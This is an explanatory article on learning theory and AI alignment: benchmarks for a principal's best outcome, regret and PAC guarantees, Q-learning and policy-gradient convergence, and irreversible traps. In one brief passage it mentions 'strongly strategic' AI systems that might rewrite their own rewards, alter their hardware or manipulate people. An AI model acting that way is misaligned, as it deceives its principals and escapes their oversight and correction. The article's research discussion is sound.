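# Whether an aligned learning agent reaches its principal's best achievable outcome

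## What counts as the principal's best achievable outcome?

A learning agent is a system that acts, observes what follows, and changes how it acts in response. It usually acts on behalf of a principal, the person or body whose interests it should serve. For example, a warehouse robot moves stock for a firm, and a software agent books travel for its user. Research on AI alignment studies how to build agents that do serve their principals' interests. Whether an aligned agent with enough experience brings its principal the best result open to her depends first on what "the best result open to her" means, and theorems in this area use at least five different quantities as the standard.

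### Policies, rewards, value and regret

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that scores how things are going. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A situation can include the whole history so far, so a single policy can describe an agent that behaves differently after a thousand trials than it did as a novice.

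The true reward scores outcomes as the principal would judge them. An agent is aligned when it aims for the principal's true reward, whether it already knows that reward or has to learn it. Much of the theory below assumes that the agent sees the true reward after every action, but real agents mostly see a proxy reward, a function that designers wrote or trained to stand in for the true one.

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents that must learn in almost arbitrary environments, writes it as

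$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ the environment, $h$ the history up to step $t$, and $r_k$ the reward at step $k$, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight $\gamma_k$ shrinks as $k$ grows, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so an agent that receives a reward of 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6. The optimal value, $V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$, is the highest value any policy can reach from history $h$.

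Regret adds up what the agent missed. Over $m$ steps it is the reward of the best policy in hindsight minus the reward of the agent's own policy:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

The best policy can differ between these two measures because value discounts future rewards and regret in this form does not. Suppose the agent must choose once between an option that gives a reward of 1 today and nothing afterwards, and another that gives 0.5 every day. If each day counts for 0.4 of the day before, the first option has a value of 0.6 and the second 0.5. The policy with the highest value takes the first option, and its regret grows by 0.5 a day from the second day on, forever. The thesis notes that this can happen whenever the environment does not allow recovery from a choice. How the principal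 weighs sooner against later rewards is therefore part of what "best" means for her, and a theorem that fixes a discount rate assumes a particular weighting.

### The economists' problem and the AI problem

Economists studied delegation long before AI researchers did. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes their principal-agent problem as one in which a principal gives an agent authority to act for her, but the agent's actions may not reflect her best interests. For example, an employer may hire a salesman who would rather rest than work. The ideal remedy is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world.

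Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain the limits of that remedy. If both sides know everything relevant, and agreements cost nothing to write and enforce, voluntary contracts align the interests of principal and agent. Economists call the resulting outcome the first-best. Hidden information usually prevents it. The agent may know his own costs when the principal does not (adverse selection), or may act where she cannot see (moral hazard). Sometimes a contract can still achieve the first-best. For example, an agent who is indifferent to risk and has enough money can buy the whole project for a lump sum, and because he then keeps all the returns, he has an incentive to choose the most productive action. In general, no contract achieves the first-best, and the principal has to trade off the total value produced against her share of it.

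An artificial agent need not resemble the salesman. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that economists model agents with desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI arises entirely because the principal knows the correct reward function and the agent does not. In their view, designers could program that function in if they could characterise it.

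This is a fair account of the design stage, but the contrast weakens once the system exists. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that once developers have started an agent on a particular reward function, any difference between that function and what people value brings the conflict of interest back. The agent and the human each pursue their own reward, and each may leave the other worse off. They call such systems weakly strategic, and reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people. "Program it in" also skips a step, because developers who train an agent on a reward still have to find out what goal the training produced. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation built around the same cooperative model, traces the problem to incomplete or incorrect incentives and allows for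 several principals at once.

The distinction affects what the principal can achieve. Communication can close an information gap, though it may use resources. A gap in interests remains even when both sides know everything, and the principal has to give something up to bridge it.

### Five benchmarks

A benchmark in a theorem is the policy or outcome used to judge the agent's performance. A small example shows how the candidate benchmarks differ. The principal wants either A or B, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She gets 1 if the agent delivers the one she wants and 0 if it delivers the other. A safe option, C, gives her 0.6 in either case.

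The most demanding benchmark is the optimum with full knowledge, which is what an agent would earn if it knew the true environment and the true reward from the start. In the example, that agent delivers the right item every time and earns 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this benchmark in their experiments. They define a robot's regret as the reward it would have collected if it had known the human's preferences, minus the reward it collected by acting on its estimate of them.

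An agent that does not know the wish can do no better than the best policy given its information. If the human stays silent, delivering A or B earns 0.5 on average and C earns 0.6, so the benchmark is 0.6. To state this in general, let the agent assign a probability $w(\nu)$ to each environment $\nu$ it might be in, and let $\xi$ be the mixture of all of them with those weights. A policy that maximises value in the mixture is Bayes-optimal. At the start of the agent's life,

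$$V^{*}_{\xi} \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{*}_{\nu}$$

so the best value under uncertainty never exceeds the average of the best values with full knowledge. The reason is simple enough. The agent has to pick one policy for all the environments, and in no single one of them can that policy beat the policy made for it. In the example the two sides of the inequality are 0.6 and 1, and the difference of 0.4 is the most that it could be worth paying to learn the wish.

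A weakness of this benchmark is that it takes the agent's probabilities as given. An agent that wrongly puts 95% on A will deliver A, expect 0.95 and earn 0.5, yet its choice is correct by its own beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme example called a dogmatic prior, under which the agent believes that any departure from some chosen policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. Almost any computable policy is Bayes-optimal under a suitable dogmatic prior, as long as the policy is expected to earn a little reward. Requiring only that no other policy do at least as well in every computable environment and better in one would avoid priors, but the thesis proves that every policy meets this requirement.

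So far the human has been part of the environment. The best joint policy is the pair of human and agent policies that together earn the most reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her own preferences. It is the benchmark for assistance games, in which human and agent share one reward that only the human knows. Suppose the agent can ask which item she wants, which reduces the reward by 0.1, and her policy is to answer truthfully. The pair then earns 0.9. If her answers were wrong with probability $q$, asking and then following the answer would earn $0.9 - q$, which still beats C as long as $q$ is below 0.3.

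A lower standard is the performance of a mentor, a trusted human or policy to whom the agent can hand over a decision. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that one such agent's value in the limit at least matches the mentor's, and they stress that the mentor need not be close to optimal. If the mentor is a colleague who guesses the principal's wish correctly three times in four, the benchmark is 0.75.

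Two agents earn very different marks on these standards. One always takes C, the other always asks:

| Benchmark | Level | Always takes C (earns 0.6) | Always asks (earns 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum with full knowledge | 1 | 0.4 short | 0.1 short |
| Best policy given the agent's information, human silent | 0.6 | meets it | 0.3 above |
| Best joint policy, with a question costing 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 short | meets it |
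| Mentor who is right three times in four | 0.75 | 0.15 short | 0.15 above |

The agent that always takes C is therefore optimal in one sense, but in another it misses a third of the achievable joint reward. A designer who proved the first property and never considered questions would have no sign of this loss.

The fifth benchmark, the Stackelberg value, is for players whose interests differ. It is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first, with the other player then responding as suits it best. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, define it for a principal who commits to sending signals $s$ with probabilities $\pi_s$ and to a decision $x_s$ for each signal. After each signal the agent takes whichever action $a$ maximises its own utility $v$, and the principal receives her utility $u$:

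$$U^{*} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{s}\pi_s \max_{a_s \in \arg\max_{a} v(x_s,a)} u(x_s,a_s)$$

The inner maximum means that an agent with two equally good actions picks the one the principal prefers. Suppose now that the agent knows the principal's wish, but delivering A or B costs it 0.3 in effort while C costs it nothing. Without payment, it delivers C and the principal gets 0.6. If she commits to paying 0.3 for the right item, the agent is indifferent between that item and C, so it delivers the right item and she keeps 0.7, her Stackelberg value in this example. More information would not recover the other 0.3, because neither of them lacks any. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses the Stackelberg value to separate fair dealing from manipulation. By its definition, a leader manipulates a learning follower if she can keep earning more than that value by a constant margin per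 round.

### The forms a guarantee takes

After choosing a benchmark, we still have to decide how closely, how soon and how reliably the agent must approach it. Suppose the agent plays the A/B/C game for $T$ rounds and sees the payoffs after each. If the principal's wish stays the same, an agent that tries A in the first round learns everything it needs. It loses half a point on average in that round and nothing afterwards, so its average regret per round is $0.5/T$. An agent that asks once loses only 0.1 points in total. If the wish is instead chosen at random every round, the agent can't learn the next wish from past payoffs, and one that always takes C falls behind the full-knowledge optimum by $0.4T$. No learning method can close that gap without a question or some other clue.

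The strictest standard is optimality from the start, which requires $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$ after every history. An agent is guaranteed to meet this standard only if it knows the true environment in advance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observe in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent in an unknown environment must spend some time exploring, during which it cannot follow the optimal policy. A Bayes-optimal agent is optimal from the first step, but only relative to its prior.

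Lattimore and Hutter therefore define two strengths of optimality in the limit. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time tends to zero, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current situation, a drawback that Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge. Suppose an agent has fallen into a trap, a state from which the best outcome can no longer be reached. It still counts as optimal because no agent could do better from there, but that is little help to the principal.

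Sublinear regret means that $R_m/m$ tends to zero. It compares the agent with a policy that acted well from the first step, so reward lost by falling into a trap counts as regret. But it allows an agent to keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, and an agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its regret is only 10 after a thousand steps and 20 after a million. Yet the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value does not shrink to zero at the steps where it pulls the bad lever, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

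A regret bound does not distinguish a few large losses from many small ones, which matters to a principal who fears single disasters more than small steady losses. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses drug treatment as an example. The same regret bound can allow either a few severe complications or many minor side effects, and a method with an optimal bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

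Near-optimality with high probability, which the field calls "probably approximately correct" or PAC, counts mistakes instead. Dann and colleagues work with episodes, stretches of fixed length after which the task starts afresh. They let $N_{\varepsilon}$ be the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$, and require

$$P\left(N_{\varepsilon} > F(1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))\right) \le \delta$$

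where $F$ is a polynomial that also depends on the size of the problem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, serious errors stay under a known number. Errors smaller than $\varepsilon$ go uncounted, so an agent can satisfy the condition and still lose $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode for ever. Many PAC methods in fact behave like this, because they stop learning once they are close enough.

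Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm has both sublinear expected regret at all times and a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$, even if the only tasks are choices between two levers that give a random reward of 0 or 1. To keep expected regret low in every such task, the agent must keep testing the apparently worse lever forever in case it is the better one, which a finite PAC bound rules out. Their alternative, Uniform-PAC, requires bounds on the number of errors at every level of $\varepsilon$ to hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. An agent that meets this requirement converges to optimal policies and has low regret with at least that probability. The proof covers finite problems that restart after every episode, so a mistake in one episode does not affect the starting conditions of the next.

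### What a full guarantee would need

The strongest promise one could make to a principal is that her agent's results will approach the best that she and it could have achieved together, as scored by her true reward and counted from the first step. Such a promise rests on five assumptions:

- Learning converges: given the right reward and enough experience, the agent's learning method arrives at the best policy and does not settle on a worse one.
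- No early mistake is final: whatever the agent does while it is still ignorant, the best outcome remains within reach.
- Training instils the intended goal: an agent that developers train on a reward goes on pursuing what that reward measures when it meets new situations.
- The reward states what the principal wants: the function that the agent maximises ranks outcomes as she would, or the agent can learn her ranking from her.
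- Other parties' interests do not interfere: neither interests of the agent's own nor those of the people and systems it deals with pull the result away from what is best for her.

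## With the right reward, does learning find the best policy?

An agent that sees the principal's true reward after every action and can recover from any mistake still has to learn what its actions lead to. Learning theory has proofs that an agent with enough experience will find the best policy in small worlds. These guarantees become weaker as worlds get larger, and they cover little of what happens when the agent learns with a neural network.

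Most of this theory describes the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position, load and battery level. If those chances also depend on something left out of the state, such as the time of day, the description is wrong and the theorems no longer apply as they stand.

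### Q-learning

In Q-learning the agent keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The entry estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it updates that one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

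Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the current entry is 2, the robot receives a reward of 1, and the best entry in the next state is 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bracket equals 5.5 and the entry moves from 2 to 2.35. The agent needs only the table and not a model of its environment.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry in the Q-learning table converges to its true optimal value with probability 1. An agent that then picks the action with the highest entry in each state follows an optimal policy. The proof constructs an artificial decision process by replaying the agent's past steps, and the optimal values of this process are exactly the current table entries. As the agent accumulates steps, the artificial process approaches the real one, so the table entries approach the true optimal values.

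The theorem needs bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for each pair, and learning rates that shrink at the right speed. For every state and action, the rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ used on successive tries must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. Their sum is infinite, so the agent can correct any starting estimate. The sum of their squares is finite, so the noise in individual rewards averages out. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second condition, and with random rewards the estimates never settle.

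The most demanding condition is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may seem strong, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes are random. Suppose one action gives a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. The first action is twice as good on average, yet after 50 tries there is a 60% chance that the agent has seen only zeros from it, and more tries reduce that chance but never bring it to zero.

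The theorem is about the table, and the agent can act worse than the table would allow. An agent that picks a random action one time in ten, forever, can satisfy the condition and learn a perfect table. But it also keeps losing reward at a constant rate, so its regret grows without limit. Singh and colleagues point out that methods like Q-learning can at least separate exploration from control, because the update uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. To benefit from an accurate table, the principal needs the agent to explore less and less over time. The theorem doesn't provide a schedule for this or a time by which the table will be accurate.

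### How long learning takes

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on an agent's regret while it learns. Their algorithm, UCRL2, records what followed each action in each state and works out which environments are still statistically plausible. It picks the plausible environment that offers the most reward and follows a near-optimal policy for it until there is enough new data to recompute. The agent does well if the real environment is as rewarding as the chosen one, and otherwise it gathers data that rule the chosen one out.

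The speed of learning depends on how easily the agent can get from place to place. Jaksch and colleagues measure this with the diameter,

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[T(s' \mid \pi, s)\right]$$

where $T(s' \mid \pi, s)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to reach $s'$ from $s$. In words, $D$ is the average length of the best route between the two states that are hardest to connect. A trap makes the diameter infinite, because no route leads out of it.

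Their benchmark is the best average reward per step that any policy can earn in the long run. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}$$

This grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the regret is sublinear, which is close to what a principal would want.

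Even in a small world, the bound is uninformative for a long time. Suppose a world has 20 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10, and let $\delta$ be 0.05. After a million steps, the formula allows a regret of about 62 million, although an agent can't lose more than one million in that time. The bound rules out nothing until it drops below the number of steps, which happens at about 5.9 billion steps, or 187 years at one action per second. It guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after about 700 billion steps (a simplified corollary in the paper gives 1.45 trillion). The robot's world may also be larger. If it has 20 positions and 10 battery levels, it has 200 states, and the bound rules out nothing until about 700 billion steps, even if the diameter stays at 10.

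These figures don't predict how long UCRL2 takes, because the bound has to hold for the worst environment and its proof uses loose constants. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for any algorithm there is some environment in which it loses at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on average. With 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30, this is about 37,000 after a billion steps, while the upper bound still allows the loss of all available reward. UCRL2's worst-case loss could be anywhere between the two. Jaksch and colleagues show that expected regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$ when the best policy is clearly better than the second best. So the theory supports eventual success in a finite world without traps, but a principal can get almost no usable deadline from it.

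### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy gradient methods skip the table of values and change the policy itself, a little at a time, in whatever direction raises its value. A common version gives each action in each state a number $\theta_{s,a}$ and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\theta_{s,a})}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta_{s,a'})}$$

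The value of such a policy is not a concave function of the $\theta$s, so gradient ascent could in principle settle on a policy that isn't the best. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that it does reach the best policy in the tabular case, where every state and action has its own $\theta$. Their theorem assumes small enough steps, exact gradients and training that starts in every state with some positive probability. An agent that learns only from experience doesn't have exact gradients, because it must estimate them from the rewards it sees.

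The formula for the gradient explains why starting everywhere helps:

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi_\theta}}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. If the agent rarely visits a state or rarely picks an action, the update is tiny even when the advantage is large. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the method still reaches the optimum when some states are never starting points in training.

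Agarwal and colleagues also construct a long corridor with a reward only at the far end, this time for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If the agent always starts at the near end and picks the right action less than a quarter of the time, the gradient nearly vanishes. For a corridor with 1,002 states, their result puts the gradient below $10^{-119}$, while the policy's value is at least 125 short of the optimum. A method that stops when the gradient is small would stop there. However, they note that algorithms built to explore can solve the corridor in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length.

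Good coverage of the states doesn't guarantee speed either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, gave the learner exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and an equal chance of starting in any state. They then built an environment with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

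updates to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The difficulty comes from a chain of key states. The number of updates needed to learn each one is at least about the number needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The gradient formula makes such delays plausible because updates lower a good action's probability while it still looks bad, and the low probability then slows its recovery.

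This result covers one method in an artificial environment that needs a very large number of states. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, avoids the problem. It multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta A(s,a)/(1-\gamma))$ and then normalises, so how often the agent visits a state no longer affects the size of the step. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, whatever the number of states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, where values can be as high as 100, it comes within 1 of the optimum in at most 20,000 updates. Li and colleagues see this contrast as an explanation for why PPO and TRPO, two widely used training methods related to natural policy gradient, work well in practice. But each of these updates uses exact advantages for every action, and an agent in an unknown world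 would spend most of its effort obtaining them.

### What neural networks take away

A table of values is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera, because the robot will hardly ever see the same image twice. Such agents use function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable weights, usually a neural network, estimates values for states the agent has never met. Changing a weight to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

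Two states are enough to show the danger. Let all rewards be zero, and let state 1 always lead to state 2, which leads back to itself. The true value of both states is 0. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and of state 2 as $2w$, so the single weight $w = 0$ would be exactly right. Suppose that the agent learns from a stock of recorded steps, all of them from state 1 to state 2. With one action per state, the Q-learning update becomes

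$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, every update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. A starting error of 1 grows to about 2,200 after a hundred updates, and it keeps growing.

Recorded steps from state 2 to itself would shrink $w$, each multiplying it by 0.96. With one of these for every step from state 1, $w$ would still grow, but with two it would shrink. An agent that learned from its own steps as it took them would see plenty of these, because it would stay in state 2. If the values were kept in a table, the imbalance would do no harm as long as both states kept appearing. In Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, which has more states and weights, the weights also grow without limit, even though the rewards are all zero and the formula can represent the right answer exactly.

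This comes from combining function approximation, learning from one's own estimates, and learning from data produced by a different policy, which researchers call the deadly triad. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood, even though its neural-network version, the deep Q-network, is among the most successful algorithms in practice.

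Several results recover part of the guarantee for linear formulas, which are much simpler than neural networks. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) gives conditions under which linear Q-learning converges with probability 1 while the agent explores with a fixed policy. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* reports a provably stable variant, which slows changes in the learning target and caps the estimates. It needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, apart from an error that more samples don't remove and that depends on how well the formula can fit the true values.

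Policy gradient methods can get stuck at a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves although better ones exist. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that with linear features there can be exponentially many such maxima. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the features, softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy with any constant learning rate. The proof covers only bandits, which have a single state and a choice among several actions, so it leaves out the delayed consequences that made learning so slow in Li and colleagues' environment.

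Agarwal and colleagues put a price on imperfect fit. For natural policy gradient with a restricted class of policies, the shortfall contains a term of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\infty}\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the smallest average squared error that the class allows, and $D_{\infty}$ measures how poorly the training states cover those that an optimal policy visits. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99, $D_{\infty}$ be 10 and the typical error be one thousandth. The term then comes to about 3 on a scale of 100, and further training leaves it there. A principal might well accept a loss of that size. To rely on it, though, she would need to know $D_{\infty}$, which depends on the optimal policy that nobody has yet found.

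### When no hypothesis is exactly true

UCRL2 works because the true environment is almost certainly among those it considers plausible. This relies on realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that this assumption is often unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. An exact description would need an astronomical number of states, and the world is far more complex than the agent modeling it. Other people and machines make the problem harder because they may respond to the agent's earlier actions. Jaksch and colleagues can handle an environment that changes a limited number of times, but they cite work showing that an opponent who sets rewards in response to the learner's history can make its losses grow in proportion to time.

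One remedy is to accept a regret bound with an extra term that depends on the distance between the world and the nearest hypothesis. That loss recurs every round and never averages out. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, infra-Bayesianism, instead changes what a hypothesis is. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will follow an action, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions. Any member of the set may apply each time, and which one applies may depend on the agent's past behaviour. The agent can then be right about some regularities without making predictions about anything else.

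Because a hypothesis leaves so much open, Appel and Kosoy score the agent against a cautious benchmark. For each action they take the worst expected reward that hypothesis $M$ allows, and then they choose the action for which this worst case is best:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\left[r(a,o)\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes after acting. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a crowded corridor or by a longer route outside. It knows that the parcel will arrive on time with probability 0.6 by the outside route, and with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9 through the corridor. The benchmark is 0.6, so a robot that always goes outside has no regret. If the corridor's true probability is 0.9, the principal loses an average of 0.3 on-time deliveries per parcel, but the regret is still zero.

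The guarantee is stronger than this example suggests, because several hypotheses can be true at once and a good algorithm has low regret against all of the true ones. If the robot also considers the true hypothesis that the corridor works at least 80% of the time, its average must approach 0.8. How well the principal does therefore depends on the most useful true hypothesis the agent considers. Appel and Kosoy don't ask for a stronger guarantee because earlier work found that in some such environments, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

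For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, they prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. For large $T$, this improves on an earlier bound that grew as $T^{2/3}$. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$. The result is more realistic, but an agent still needs at least one true hypothesis, and nobody yet knows how to run the general method at scale.

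### How accurate a world model has to be

An agent that sets tax rates can't try every rate in every economic situation. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) ask what such an agent would have to know in advance. Their principal is a society, and the reward is a kind of average of its members' well-being. They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable discounted welfare with probability at least $1-\delta$.

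They prove that such a policy exists, and that a computer could in principle carry it out, if the agent has a world model $\hat{p}$ close enough to the true dynamics $p$:

$$\sup_{s,a} D_{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat{p}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right) < \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2}$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, for the state and action the model describes worst. $\Delta W$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible welfare. If $\varepsilon$ is 10% of that range and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the divergence must stay below $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. For an event that happens half the time, the model's estimate must lie between about 49.975% and 50.025%. Getting the standard error down to that size would take about four million observations. The condition applies to every action in every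 state, including those that no society has ever tried. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the tolerance is a hundred times tighter.

The condition is only sufficient, so a less accurate model might also work. Planning is a separate obstacle, because the policy in their proof simulates possible futures from each decision, then further futures from each of those. With a perfect world model, only two actions to choose from and the same tolerances, their formulas require more than $10^{690}$ simulated steps per decision. Berdoz and Wattenhofer did not aim for efficiency, and a better algorithm could cut this number. They see the accuracy of the model as the harder problem, partly because the agent would need the true model to measure that accuracy exactly. They think such policies are unlikely to serve as a primary tool for social decisions.

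A more practical proposal is to put a filter around an agent whose workings nobody understands. The filter blocks any action unless it can verify, using the world model, that an acceptable level of welfare would still be achievable afterward. This approach doesn't aim to find the best policy. It works with a world model of any quality, but a worse model lets fewer actions through, and with a poor enough model the agent does nothing.

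## Can an agent learn without mistakes that cannot be undone?

UCRL2's regret bound is informative only if the agent can get back from every state it might reach. Without that assumption, no learner is guaranteed to succeed, even in a very small world.

Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to a room that gives 0 forever. In the other possible world, the rooms are swapped. Neither room has an exit, and the two worlds look the same from outside.

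Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks the left door. The agent has the same information in both worlds, so $p$ is the same in both. It fails with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second, and the larger of these is at least one half. Its expected regret after $T$ steps therefore satisfies

$$\max(R_T^{\text{left}}, R_T^{\text{right}}) = T\,\max(1-p,\;p) \ge \frac{T}{2}$$

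So every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds. More data can't help, because the agent observes nothing useful until it has entered a room it can't leave. Even if the agent is perfectly aligned and sees the true reward at every step, the principal has no better guarantee than a coin toss would give.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of the same form and describes two ways theorists usually avoid the problem. Some assume that the world has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or score each episode from wherever the earlier ones left the agent. Under that scoring, an agent that ruins itself in the first episode incurs no further regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good regret bounds of this kind, if they cover enough environments, eventually enter every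 trap they encounter.

### Exploring too little and exploring too much

A Bayesian agent may never become optimal, even if it carefully weighs the danger of each experiment against what it could learn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed this for AIXI, the standard idealisation of such an agent, which is Bayes-optimal for a mixture that includes every computable environment. AIXI's prior can keep it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that prior.

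Given any computable policy $\pi$, the proof builds the dogmatic prior from an ordinary mixture $\xi$ of environments and an added environment $\nu$. The added environment behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The prior gives $\nu$ a probability of about 95% and $\xi$ about 5%. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so these probabilities never change. The expected value of deviating is then at most 0.048, because deviating earns reward only if $\nu$ is false. The agent will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above 0.05 from doing so. If $\pi$ always pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0.1, the agent may never find out that the lever next to it gives 1.

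The choice of prior matters much less for prediction than for action. An agent that only predicts a computable sequence sees the next item whatever it guessed, so a poor prior adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, and Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but, in general, not the value of those it doesn't take.

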